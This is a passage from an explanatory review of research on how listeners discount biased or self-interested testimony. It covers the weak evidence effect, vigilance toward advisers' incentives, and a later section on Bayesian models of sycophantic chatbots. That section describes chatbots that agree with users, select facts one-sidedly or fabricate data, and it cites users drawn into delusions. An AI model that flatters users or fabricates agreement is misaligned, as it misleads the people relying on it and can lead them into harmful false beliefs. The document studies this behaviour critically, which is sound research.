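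Psychologists use the term "weak evidence effect" for cases where evidence that supports a conclusion when taken alone makes people believe it less. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a prosecutor calls a single witness who has only circumstantial evidence, and the juror becomes more inclined to think the defendant innocent. In their model, the speaker chooses among possible utterances, and will usually have strong evidence and show it if the conclusion is true. When the conclusion is false, strong evidence is often unavailable and the speaker has to use something weaker. A listener is therefore more likely to hear weak evidence when the conclusion is false.

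Weak evidence counts against a speaker's case only if the speaker would have known of any stronger evidence. A teacher who writes only that James has "very good handwriting" damages his application, because she would know if he had greater merits. The same remark from someone who has seen only his handwriting should not harm it.

Other theories also predict the weak evidence effect without assuming that listeners think about the speaker. People might, for example, start with a minimum standard for a good argument and count anything below it as evidence against the claim. Barnett and colleagues therefore looked for a prediction that only their account makes: weak evidence should backfire only for people who expect the speaker to show the strongest evidence available.

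### The Stick Contest

Their experiment, the Stick Contest, is a simplified trial. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, with every length equally likely. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides that they average less. Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one. The judge knows these rules, including which contestant is rewarded for which verdict.

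The table shows the effect of selection when sticks are measured in whole inches. It gives the probability that the average is above 5 inches after the contestant arguing for "longer" has shown one stick. Before any stick is shown, this probability is 47%, slightly under half because the average may be exactly 5 inches.

| Stick shown | If the contestant picked it at random | If it is the longest of the five |
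|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 54% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 61% | 20% |
| 8 inches | 68% | 46% |
| 9 inches | 74% | 69% |

The first column of percentages is for a contestant with β = 0, and the second is for one with a very large β. A 6-inch stick is above average, but if it is the longest of the five, the other four are probably short enough to bring the average well below 5 inches. Even an 8-inch stick doesn't help the contestant's case if the judge is sure that there isn't a longer one.

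Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online and kept the 723 who completed the task and passed the attention checks. Participants first imagined being the contestants, with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which stick each contestant would show first. They then acted as the judge, saw one stick, and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 (definitely shorter) to 100 (definitely longer). The length of this stick varied between participants. For half of the participants, the contestant arguing for "shorter" went first, with the sticks reversed to match.

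In the first phase, 67% of participants expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. Weak evidence backfired with these participants. After seeing a stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, they gave an average judgment of 34.7, where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant. The other 33%, who had expected a weaker stick, averaged 50.1 after the same evidence. An earlier sample of 708 people gave similar results, with an average of 37.5 among those who expected the strongest stick. Participants' explanations often matched the theory. One wrote that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there".

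These participants discounted much less than their stated expectations implied. A judge who was certain of seeing the longest stick should have answered about 3, not 34.7. The best-fitting β was 2.26, which implies only a moderate bias. By the whole-inch calculation, a contestant with this β who held both a 9-inch and a 6-inch stick would show the 9-inch one only about twice as often. The exact value is somewhat uncertain, because the best fit also lowered every predicted judgment by 11 points to allow for how people used the scale.

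Barnett and colleagues then compared their persuasion model with the minimum-standard theory, using a score that rewards accurate predictions and penalises flexibility (lower is better). They fitted the best version of their model separately to two groups of participants, divided by what they had expected contestants to show. It scored −16.4, and the best minimum-standard model scored −13.3. This lead is small, since each score has a standard error of about 9, and the two theories tied without the separate fitting. The comparison also gave the persuasion model an advantage, because no version of the minimum-standard model could use participants' expectations. A minimum-standard model with a different standard for each group might have done as well. Barnett and colleagues accept that the two theories could be combined, with people setting the standard according to who is speaking.

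The better evidence for the researchers' account is therefore the difference between the two groups, which they had predicted. But they did not assign people to expect strong or weak evidence, and those who expected weaker sticks might have been less attentive or motivated, which could have affected both answers. The researchers found little sign of this, as the groups did about equally well on further checks for consistent answers. They suggest training people to expect one kind of speaker or the other, which would test the cause more directly. Everyone also played the contestant before playing the judge, and may have thought about the contestants' strategy only because they had just answered questions about it. The results show that people can discount evidence in this way after such a prompt, but not how often they do so unprompted.

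### Stretching words

Speakers who use vague words have more freedom than contestants in the Stick Contest, who cannot invent sticks. RSA models of words such as "probably" normally assume, as *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty* does, that the speaker wants the listener to end up sharing her probabilities. Vignero's *Updating on Biased Probabilistic Testimony* drops this assumption. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the model uses RSA to describe deceptive talk about probabilities and lets listeners discount for the biases they perceive in a speaker. Barnett and colleagues describe it as similar to their own model, applied to speakers who stretch words such as "possibly" and "probably".

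In a simplified example, a homeowner asks a roofer whether a repair will last ten years. Before hearing the answer, the homeowner considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. An impartial roofer says "probably" if the chance is at least 60%, and "possibly" otherwise. A roofer who wants the job says "probably" if the chance is at least 40%.

| Homeowner's estimate that the repair will last | Hears "probably" | Hears "possibly" |
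|---|---|---|
| Assumes an impartial roofer | 80% | 30% |
| Allows for the roofer's interest | 70% | 20% |

The vigilant homeowner lowers both estimates. "Possibly" is worse news from a roofer who exaggerates than from one who doesn't, because the exaggerator would have said "probably" if that were even close to justified.

A listener can apply the same reasoning without any probabilities. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) considers speakers who want to persuade regardless of the truth, but whose lies still depend on it. A "guidance relation" specifies which claims each true state could lead the speaker to make. A listener who knows this relation can conclude that the truth is one of the states that could have led to the claim. For example, if a hotel owner never exaggerates a rating by more than one star, a listener who hears "four stars" can conclude that the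 hotel has three or four. How much the listener learns depends on the relation, and the claim is uninformative if the owner would make it about any hotel.

Real speakers may not follow any simple rule. In *Modeling manipulative language use*, Macuch Silva, Cummins and Franke fitted an RSA model to the choices people made in an experiment. The model's speaker trades off informativeness against argumentative strength. Some choices were more manipulative than the model could explain, so a listener who relied on it would sometimes discount the evidence too little.

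### Persuaders who hold back

If listeners discount one-sided evidence, a persuader may do better by not showing its strongest evidence. Some participants in the Stick Contest thought so. One participant, who expected contestants to begin with a weaker stick, described the strategy as "show some variation to gain trust".

Barnett and colleagues sketch a model of a speaker who expects the listener to judge both the facts and the speaker's bias from what the speaker says. This speaker chooses utterances that support its conclusion without making it look too biased. Adding this third level of reasoning improved the model's score from −16.4 to −18.3 (lower is better) but left a second measure of fit unchanged, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the three-level model.

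Holding back favourable evidence helps a speaker only if the listener is unsure how the speaker chooses what to show. A judge who is certain that the contestant always shows the longest stick puts the probability of "longer" at 69% after seeing a 9-inch stick and 46% after an 8-inch one. If the contestant hides a 9-inch stick to look moderate, this judge will think there isn't one. Similarly, if a selective assistant volunteers an unfavourable review to seem fair, a user who is certain that it is selective will assume that the other review was unfavourable too.

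Yet advertisers sometimes volunteer unfavorable facts about their own products. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economics paper on biased experts, cites an advertisement for the database program dBase IV which admitted that the software cost more than competing products and handled errors worse. The paper argues that earlier models cannot easily explain this, because they usually treat a speaker's information as a single item that the speaker can either prove or not prove.

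Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, tested whether people include opposing evidence and whether doing so makes them seem fairer. They asked 566 people to imagine being journalists writing about climate change or a local election. Each participant saw the views of 5, 10 or 15 people, all but one of whom were 90% to 96% confident of the same thing. The dissenter was 4% confident. Participants could quote up to three people. Most quoted the dissenter, and they did so as often with 15 views to choose from as with 5. The average confidence across all 15 views was 87%. Three quotations that included the dissenter averaged 63%, which is further from 87% than the 93% they would have averaged without the dissenter.

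A second study showed the resulting articles to 571 readers. Those who saw only agreement were much more likely to call the journalist biased. Perfors and colleagues suggest that this suspicion may cause a "strong evidence effect", in which stronger evidence does not always produce stronger conclusions. But the one-sided articles still convinced their readers more, with confidence at 82.8% compared with 69.0% when the dissenter appeared. A journalist who cared only about persuading these readers should therefore still have left the dissenter out. The researchers also note that participants may have included the dissenter for reasons other than looking fair, such as conveying the full range of opinion.

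Giving too many reasons can arouse suspicion even when nobody has hidden anything. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues model a speaker for whom giving reasons takes effort, so she saves them for listeners she expects to disagree. If a colleague gives four reasons for taking the bus to work, a listener who saw nothing odd about it may start to wonder what is wrong with the bus. In their experiment, people inferred from unnecessary reasons that the speaker had expected disagreement. This also seemed to make the reasons less convincing, although Pulapura and colleagues say the effect needs further testing. The listener only has to ask why the speaker thought he would need convincing, even if he doesn't suspect her of selecting evidence or wanting anything from him.

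## Discounting advice by the adviser's incentives and goodwill

The vigilant listener in Barnett and colleagues' model already knows which conclusion the speaker favours and how strongly. People taking advice usually know less. They may know that a broker earns a commission, or that a friend gets a bonus for each new customer, and they have some idea of how much the adviser cares about them. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) model how a rational listener would combine knowledge of the adviser's incentives and goodwill. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a July 2025 preprint by the same researchers, compares the model with people's judgments in two larger experiments.

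### How the model works

The model extends RSA to a speaker who wants to influence what the listener does. Each option open to the listener brings some reward to the listener and some reward to the speaker, and the speaker adds the two together:

Joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with a λ of 1 cares only about the listener's reward, and one with a λ of 0 cares only about its own but does not wish the listener harm.

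The speaker then decides what to say. For each possible utterance u, it predicts how a literal listener would act on it:

P(speaker says u) ∝ exp(α × Σ [joint reward of option × P(literal listener takes option | u)])

The sign Σ sums the terms for all the options, and α has the same role as in standard RSA. Unlike Barnett and colleagues' speaker, this one can make false claims. In the simulations it chooses among claims such as "the first option is worth 1", and only its concern for the listener can stop it from choosing a false one.

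Finally, the vigilant listener applies Bayes' rule to find out what the options are worth to them:

P(listener's rewards | u) ∝ P(speaker says u | both parties' rewards, λ) × P(listener's rewards)

This version assumes the listener knows λ and what the speaker stands to gain. A listener who is unsure of either averages over the possibilities. Oktar and colleagues give the example of a juror who hears from a defendant and an eyewitness. The defendant gains from an acquittal whether guilty or not, so the juror learns little from a claim of innocence, while the eyewitness has almost no stake in the verdict.

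### One recommendation, several advisers

Suppose a customer is choosing between two credit cards, A and B. One is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. An adviser who knows which is better recommends card A. A literal listener would take the recommended card. α is 5, and λ is 0.2 for a selfish adviser and 0.8 for a benevolent one. If there is a commission, it is worth 1 to the adviser and only card A pays it.

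If A is the better card, the selfish adviser with a commission has a joint reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 for recommending A and 0 for recommending B. If B is the better card, recommending A still has a joint reward of 0.8, from the commission alone, and recommending B has only 0.2. The adviser therefore recommends A with a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.6)) = 0.95 in the second. Because these probabilities are so close, the customer learns almost nothing from a recommendation of A.

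| Adviser who recommends card A | Would say so if A is better | Would say so if B is better | Customer's belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no commission | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Selfish, commission on A | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Benevolent, no commission | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Benevolent, commission on A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A selfish adviser would recommend the card that pays him commission even if the other card were better for the customer, so his recommendation gives her little reason to think it is the better one. The same recommendation from a benevolent adviser is still good evidence, because he would give up the commission if the other card were better for her. If she can't tell which kind of adviser she has, she ends up with a probability of 0.67 that the recommended card is better for her.

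Explaining away can occur without a conflict of interest. In this example the commission is unrelated to which card is better, and the adviser would be just as happy if the card he is paid to sell suited her. Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on. Rain becomes less likely, even if someone switches the sprinkler on at random, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the water.

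Advice is more convincing when it goes against the adviser's interest. If the selfish adviser recommends card B and forgoes his commission, the customer's belief that B is better rises to 0.88, higher than if he had no commission at all. The unfavourable report from the selective assistant in the two-review example was strong evidence for the same reason.

In the first row of the table, the selfish adviser is fairly reliable without a commission only because he cares about the customer a little. If his λ were exactly 0 and he had nothing to gain, he would recommend a card at random, because the model has no equivalent of Reid's principle of veracity.

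### Experiment 1: independent rewards

In the first of the two larger experiments, 626 participants each considered one of three scenarios: choosing a credit card, buying a house or accepting a medical treatment. In the credit card scenario, an adviser claims to have done a lot of research and says that the new DoubleCash card is the best and that the participant should definitely get it. The adviser is a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and receives a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the card was much better for them than other cards.

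*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the medical scenario for language models. A doctor diagnoses a serious fungal infection and prescribes a new drug, Zorcidac. The patient then learns that the manufacturer has been paying some of the doctors who prescribe it. The doctor may be a friend, the patient's mother, or someone the patient found online or through a recommendation.

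After these judgments, participants rated how much each informant cared about them rather than about himself or herself, and how much each incentive would matter to the person receiving it. Oktar and colleagues used the first rating, of benevolence, to set λ and the second to set the speaker's reward, so the model's predictions reflected each participant's own view of the informants. They also fitted three parameters to the data: the speaker's noise, the literal listener's noise, and the conversion from benevolence ratings to λ.

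Participants believed benevolent informants more and highly paid ones less, and pay reduced their belief less when they considered the informant benevolent. The model's predictions for the 16 combinations correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicine. The model predicted individual participants' ratings less well, with correlations that were positive for 85% of participants and averaged 0.60.

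These high correlations are weaker support than they look. The averages mostly rise with closeness and fall with money, and a much cruder rule can reproduce this pattern. The rule takes the informant's benevolence and subtracts the size of the incentive:

Belief in the advice = λ − speaker's reward

This linear heuristic fitted the overall responses slightly better than the Bayesian model. It scored 31,772 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for each fitted parameter (lower is better), and the Bayesian model scored 32,432. The heuristic has no fitted parameters and the Bayesian model has three, but this difference accounts for only 6 of the roughly 660 points between them. The gap is large because there were about 10,000 ratings. The two models explained almost the same share of the variance, 31.9% for the heuristic and 31.7% for the Bayesian model.

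The Bayesian model better captured how goodwill and money interact. In the example with two cards, the heuristic lowers its score by 1 when the commission appears, whoever the adviser is. The Bayesian customer lowers her belief by 0.22 if the adviser is selfish and by only 0.03 if he is benevolent. The heuristic even ranks a selfish adviser without a commission above a benevolent adviser with one. To isolate this difference, Oktar and colleagues looked at how much ratings changed from one incentive to the next, such as from no bonus to $10, an amount for which a stranger might mislead someone but a friend probably wouldn't. On these changes the Bayesian model scored 12,489, which is better than the heuristic's 12,672. This exploratory analysis shows that participants did more than subtract one number from another, but not that they reasoned through the speaker's choice.

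### Experiment 2: shared rewards

The two accounts make opposite predictions when the adviser and listener gain together. A listener using the heuristic still discounts the advice because of the incentive, while a Bayesian listener should count the incentive in the advice's favor. In a second experiment, with 555 participants, Oktar and colleagues changed each scenario to link the adviser's gain to the listener's. The card company split the referral bonus equally between the recommender and the person signing up. The houses with high commissions were good houses whose owners needed to sell urgently and had cut the price steeply. The drug company paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

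The researchers also added a number ρ (rho) to the Bayesian model, ranging from −1 to 1, to represent how the speaker's and listener's rewards are related. At 0 the rewards are independent, as in the first experiment. At 1 the options that are good for the speaker are always good for the listener, and at −1 they are always bad for the listener. They estimated ρ from participants' answers to a question about whether a large reward for the adviser would also benefit the participant.

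Larger incentives now raised participants' ratings. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios. The heuristic's correlations turned negative: −0.59 for credit cards, −0.21 for houses and −0.49 for medicine, although only the first was clearly different from zero. The Bayesian model also scored better on the Akaike criterion, by 411 points, even after being penalized for the extra parameters it needed to represent ρ. Oktar and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance.

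Oktar and colleagues acknowledge that a heuristic that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have done well here. But it would have failed in the first experiment, and no single linear rule fits both. People might switch between two simple rules depending on the situation. Oktar and colleagues answer that switching would be useful only as far as it approximates what their model prescribes. That seems right as a defence of the model as a standard for good reasoning, but people may still reason by switching, since they need only notice whether the adviser's gain helps or hurts them to know which rule to use.

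A more basic problem with reading these results as evidence of trust is that participants rated the option, not the adviser's honesty, and the new scenarios made the option itself better as the incentive grew. Someone who signs up for a card with a $1,000 shared bonus receives $500, so participants could ignore the advice and still rate that card above one with no bonus. A heavily discounted house is likewise a good deal whatever the agent says. The medical scenario is closer to a test of trust, but the payment there is mainly evidence of the doctor's competence.

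### Aligned and independent interests

The two-card example can separate the value of the option from the value of the advice. Suppose the selfish adviser again recommends card A, but the commission may now be related to which card is better, and the customer knows this relation. In one version she also knows that card A pays the commission, as participants in the second experiment did. In the other she doesn't know which card pays it.

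| How often the better card pays the commission | Belief in A if she knows A pays: before → after advice | Belief in A if she doesn't know which pays: before → after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.90 |
| Half the time | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

If a listener knows which card pays the adviser a commission, she learns nearly everything from that fact and almost nothing more from a selfish adviser's recommendation. If she doesn't know, she can learn a great deal from the recommendation, because he will recommend the card that pays him, and that is usually the better card. She can therefore rely on his advice without thinking he is kind. An experiment would better test whether shared interests increase trust in advice if participants knew how the adviser's rewards relate to their own but not which option pays him.

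A vigilant listener can therefore trust some speakers who have something to gain. Whether the same choice would be best for both speaker and listener matters more than the size of the speaker's stake. A mountain guide roped to a client has a large personal interest in which route they take, and this gives the client more reason to believe the guide about the ice. When the speaker's and listener's interests are opposed, as in the bottom row, a customer who doesn't know which card pays should take the one the selfish adviser did not recommend.

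Sharing a reward is not enough to align two people's interests. If a card pays $100 each to the adviser and the customer but costs the customer $150 more in fees than its rival, the adviser gains $100 and the customer loses $50 if the customer takes the advice. A customer who trusted the recommendation just because both of them get a bonus would still be credulous, despite having considered the adviser's incentives. The listener has to compare how each party ranks the available options, including those the adviser did not mention.

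Beliefs about how the rewards are related may also explain a result from the first version of the study, a credit card experiment with 77 people. When the adviser was a stranger with a large bonus, participants rated the card as worse than other cards. In the model, a listener who considers the rewards independent would never do this, because a selfish speaker's advice loses its influence but does not count against the option. Oktar and colleagues note that participants seem to have considered that the card might be bad for them, which the simulation did not include. Participants may have assumed, for example, that only poor products have to pay strangers to recommend them, which would make the rewards negatively related.

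Listeners who agree about an adviser's incentives can still disagree about his goodwill. If two people with the same initial beliefs about card A hear an adviser with a personal stake recommend it, the one who thinks him benevolent will end with a belief of 0.95, and the one who thinks him selfish with 0.51. Oktar and colleagues suggest that this contributes to political polarisation. If partisans regard informants on the other side as systematically selfish, hearing the same testimony will not bring their views closer, and they may first need to revise their view of the speakers' motives.

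### From vignettes to real advice

In these experiments, nobody received real advice or lost anything by following it. Participants also rated every informant at every level of incentive, one after another, which made it obvious what the researchers were varying. Participants might pay less attention to a $100 bonus if it came up only once, in the middle of a conversation about something else.

Advisers in the scenarios differ in more than benevolence. A romantic partner knows the participant's spending habits and will hear the complaints if the card turns out badly. Either would be a good reason to give the partner's advice more weight, but the model can represent it only as a higher λ. Participants rated the advisers' benevolence after judging the advice, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their earlier answers.

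All the participants lived in the United States and were recruited through the website Prolific, where they needed an approval rating of at least 98% on previous tasks. In the second experiment, the researchers explained the shared rewards twice, with feedback in between, and then excluded a further 83 people who still misunderstood them. The results therefore come from careful participants who knew how the adviser's gain related to their own. Customers seldom get such an explanation, and an adviser who wants to look trustworthy has a reason to exaggerate how much their interests overlap.

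Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, studied advice in a game with real rewards. Two players answered the same questions in turn, and the first could send the second dishonest advice. Competition between the players made dishonest advice more common and reduced the first player's influence, as the model would predict. But the overall discount for deliberate advice was small. According to Wu and colleagues, people moved their estimates an average of 34% of the way towards the other player's advice and 37% of the way towards an answer they had secretly seen.

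The scenarios differ from ordinary life most in stating the adviser's incentive, which a listener otherwise has to find out or guess before discounting for it. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) used a game in which people guess a rectangle's size and position from clues, and found limits to how well people reason about clues that are random or deliberately misleading. Language models may have a similar weakness. Several that followed the Bayesian model closely in the scenarios barely followed it when Wu and colleagues showed them real YouTube sponsorships, and AI agents in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) often acted on harmful advice from an adviser whose aim they did not know.

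## Working out the speaker's motives from what it says

A listener who doesn't know the speaker's aim can try to infer it from the speaker's own words. The listener then has two unknowns, the state of the world and the type of speaker, and updates on both at once:

P(state, type | utterance) ∝ P(utterance | state, type) × P(state) × P(type)

This version assumes that the speaker's type is independent of the state. The middle factor is the usual speaker model, now with a separate set of probabilities for each speaker type.

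### One report and two unknowns

Suppose the user in the two-review example thinks the assistant is equally likely to be impartial or selective. Each of the four combinations of product and assistant has a prior of 0.25. The user hears a favourable report.

| Combination | Chance of a favourable report | Probability after hearing one |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, impartial assistant | 0.60 | 0.242 |
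| Bad product, impartial assistant | 0.40 | 0.161 |
| Good product, selective assistant | 0.84 | 0.339 |
| Bad product, selective assistant | 0.64 | 0.258 |

The two rows for a good product add up to 0.581, and the two for a selective assistant add up to 0.597. The user now thinks slightly better of the product and slightly worse of the assistant. An unfavourable report would instead lower the probability of a good product to 0.368 and that of a selective assistant to 0.342.

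One report cannot settle both whether the product is good and whether the assistant is selective, because either would make a favourable report more likely. Even 25 reports can leave both questions open. In the earlier example, 16 of 25 reports about a bad product were favourable. The credulous user ended with a probability of 0.94 that the product was good, and the vigilant user with 0.05. A user who is unsure about the assistant ends with 0.48, and with a probability of 0.52 that the assistant is selective, so this user has learned almost nothing about either question taken separately.

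The user now puts about 95% of the probability on two combinations, a good product with an impartial assistant and a bad product with a selective one. These are hard to tell apart because the first produces favourable reports 60% of the time and the second 64%. The user would need more than 1,300 reports on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 between them. If the user knew the assistant was impartial, about 57 reports would be enough to reach the same odds on whether the product is good.

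Invented reviews are much easier to notice than selective reporting. An assistant that made up a favourable review whenever it lacked one would give only favourable reports, and an impartial assistant has only about three chances in a million of giving 25 of those in a row, even about a good product. A selective assistant that invents nothing still reports some unfavourable reviews, so its record looks much like an impartial assistant's.

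### A chatbot that agrees with the user

The best-known application of this kind of inference is to chatbots that flatter. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why some people became dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to think he was trapped in a false universe, for example. Many commentators blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Training encourages sycophancy because users tend to reward agreeable answers. Chandra and colleagues asked whether sycophancy could have this effect on a user who reasons perfectly.

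In their model the user is unsure about a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately collects some data points that bear on the question.
3. The bot reports one data point, truthfully or not.
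4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own model of how the bot chooses.

An impartial bot picks a data point at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic bot reports whatever would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she just expressed. Suppose she says she has doubts about the flu shot, and there are two headlines that day. One is about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other is about a child who had a severe allergic reaction. The impartial bot mentions one of the two at random. The sycophantic bot mentions the allergic reaction or, if it can make things up, says the study found a link.

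The bot is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds (the sycophancy rate) and impartial in the rest. Unlike the selective assistant, which always favours the product, it has no conclusion to promote. It also has no access to the truth. If the user comes to believe something false, that is a by-product of the bot agreeing with them in many separate rounds.

Chandra and colleagues vary both the user and the bot. A naive user assumes that π is 0, which makes her a credulous listener. An informed user knows exactly how the sycophantic bot chooses, but not π, which is how often it does so. She starts with every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely and revises her beliefs about π and about vaccines together. A fabricating bot may report false data, while a factual bot may only choose which true data to report, like a chatbot that cites real sources for a one-sided answer.

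The simulations use the same numbers as the two-review example, with two data points per round instead of two reviews. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% confident of the falsehood, because someone that sure might act on it, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

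### How often users spiralled

| | Fabricating bot | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Rate climbs with π and reaches 50% when π is 1 | Lower, but still climbs with π |
| Informed user | Far lower; above the impartial baseline when π is 0.1 to 0.5, then falls from 0.6 | Also far lower than for naive users, but climbs with π and is above the baseline from 0.2 |

For naive users, both bots caused significantly more spirals than an impartial bot, even when π was only 0.1. Each report multiplies or divides the naive user's odds by 1.5, so she passes 99% once she has heard twelve more misleading reports than accurate ones. With an impartial bot, this happens by chance in about 0.7% of 100-round conversations.

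Sycophancy raises the rate because the user's belief affects what she hears next. When she doubts vaccines, she voices doubts more often, and the bot then supplies more reasons for doubt. With enough sycophancy there is a tipping point, a level of belief below which the average report pushes her further from the truth. At a π of 0.6, the tipping point with a fabricating bot is a 43% belief in the truth, and a single misleading report puts her below it by taking her from 50% to 40%. With a factual bot it is 15%, and she needs five more misleading reports than accurate ones to fall below it. There is no tipping point if π is below about 0.17 with a fabricating bot, or below about 0.42 with a factual one.

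When π is 1, the fabricating bot only echoes the user. Nothing she hears depends on the facts, so she is equally likely to become certain of the falsehood or the truth, and the spiraling rate is 50%. A factual bot with the same π still reports some facts that contradict her belief, because on some days both data points do. With these settings, about 15% of naive users would eventually spiral.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that fabricates at random instead of agreeing. It also caused spirals among naive users, but fewer than the sycophantic fabricator did at every π above 0. So feedback from the user's own opinions adds to the damage done by false statements.

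Informed users can defend themselves by noticing how often the bot agrees with them:

| How often the bot's report supports the user's opinion | When her opinion is true | When her opinion is false |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial bot | 60% | 40% |
| Factual bot that is always sycophantic | 84% | 64% |
| Fabricating bot that is always sycophantic | 100% | 100% |

An informed user soon notices when a fabricator agrees with her every time. She concludes that its reports are worthless and stays near 50%, which is why spirals become rarer once π reaches 0.6. She avoids the false belief but also learns nothing about vaccines. When π is 0.8 or more, random fabrication is more dangerous for informed users, because its errors don't follow their opinions and so there is less of a pattern to notice.

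Among informed users, the factual bot causes more spirals than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot selects facts than when it invents them, and the agreement rates support this. Factual sycophancy raises agreement by 24 percentage points in both columns, while fabrication raises it by 40 or 60, depending on the column.

### A ceiling of 1 in 99

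Probability theory limits how often this can happen to an informed user, whatever the bot does. Suppose vaccines are safe in 10,000 conversations and dangerous in another 10,000, matching the user's even prior, and the sycophancy rates follow her prior about π. Each conversation stops the first time she becomes at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous.

Her model of the bot is correct, so her confidence is justified on average: vaccines really are dangerous in at least 99% of the conversations that stop. There are only 10,000 conversations in which vaccines are dangerous, so for every 99 times she is right she can be wrong at most once, and at most 10,000/99, or 101, of the stopped conversations can be ones in which vaccines are safe. Therefore:

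P(ever 99% sure of the falsehood) ≤ 1/99 ≈ 1.01%

This ceiling holds for conversations of any length and for both factual and fabricating bots. It applies to the average risk over the user's prior on π, so the risk at one rate can exceed it if the risk at others is lower. The simulations fit this. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds* notes that the vertical axis stops at 0.015 for informed users and at 0.6 for naive ones. The worst rate for informed users was therefore no more than about one and a half times the ceiling. Naive users reached nearly fifty times the ceiling, which does not apply to them because their model of the bot is wrong.

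The same argument offers a second explanation for the factual bot's advantage. An informed user can be 99% sure and wrong only about once for every 99 times she is 99% sure and right. A heavily sycophantic fabricator gives her so little information that she seldom becomes sure of anything. A factual bot gives her real evidence, so she reaches 99% confidence more often, usually in the truth and occasionally in the falsehood. A bot can therefore cause more spirals while helping her learn more, so the spiral rate alone is a poor measure of which bot serves an informed user better.

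The title of Chandra and colleagues' paper is accurate but easy to misread. The naive users in its model apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they wrongly assume that a sycophantic speaker is impartial. The informed users have the right model of the speaker. Some rates of sycophancy still raise their risk, but only to a level close to what bad luck produces with an honest source. The paper compares this result to Bayesian persuasion, in which a strategic speaker influences a listener who knows its strategy. It acknowledges that both interventions reduce the risk, in some cases to slightly above the baseline, but argues that small increases matter at scale, quoting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

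The point about increases is fair, but the simulated percentages are not estimates for real users. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings to be plausible and say that the overall rates change with them. The ceiling changes too, because it equals the user's initial odds on the falsehood divided by 99. It is about 0.25% for someone who initially gives the falsehood a 20% chance, and 9% for someone who gives it 90%. Many of the people in the reported cases may have been closer to 90% than to 20% by the time they were relying on the chatbot.

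### What it implies for real users

*Sycophantic Chatbots* presents the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how robust people can be, so that if she is vulnerable, ordinary users will be too. Nobody can learn more from the evidence than she does, but some people may be better at resisting delusion. Someone who ignores everything a chatbot says about vaccines learns nothing from it, but also cannot spiral into delusion because of it.

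The informed user also knows far more than any warning label could teach a real person. She knows the exact rule by which the bot flatters, how strong each piece of evidence is and how many pieces the bot had to choose from, and she tracks the bot's agreement over 100 rounds without error. A user who has read that chatbots can be sycophantic may still think hers isn't, which would make her close to the naive user. Chat transcripts show that Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and liked it.

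Estimates of real sycophancy rates vary with the definition. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70% for leading models, using a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in the same benchmark behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. If only those changes count as sycophancy, the rate would be below the tipping-point threshold for even a fabricating bot.

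Flattery seems to have been much more common in the conversations that went badly. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. At that rate, an informed user in the model would almost never spiral, because the pattern is so obvious. So if the simulations explain these cases at all, they do so through the naive user, who trusts the speaker too much. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* wrongly states that the researchers did not model credulous users.

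### Later models of sycophancy

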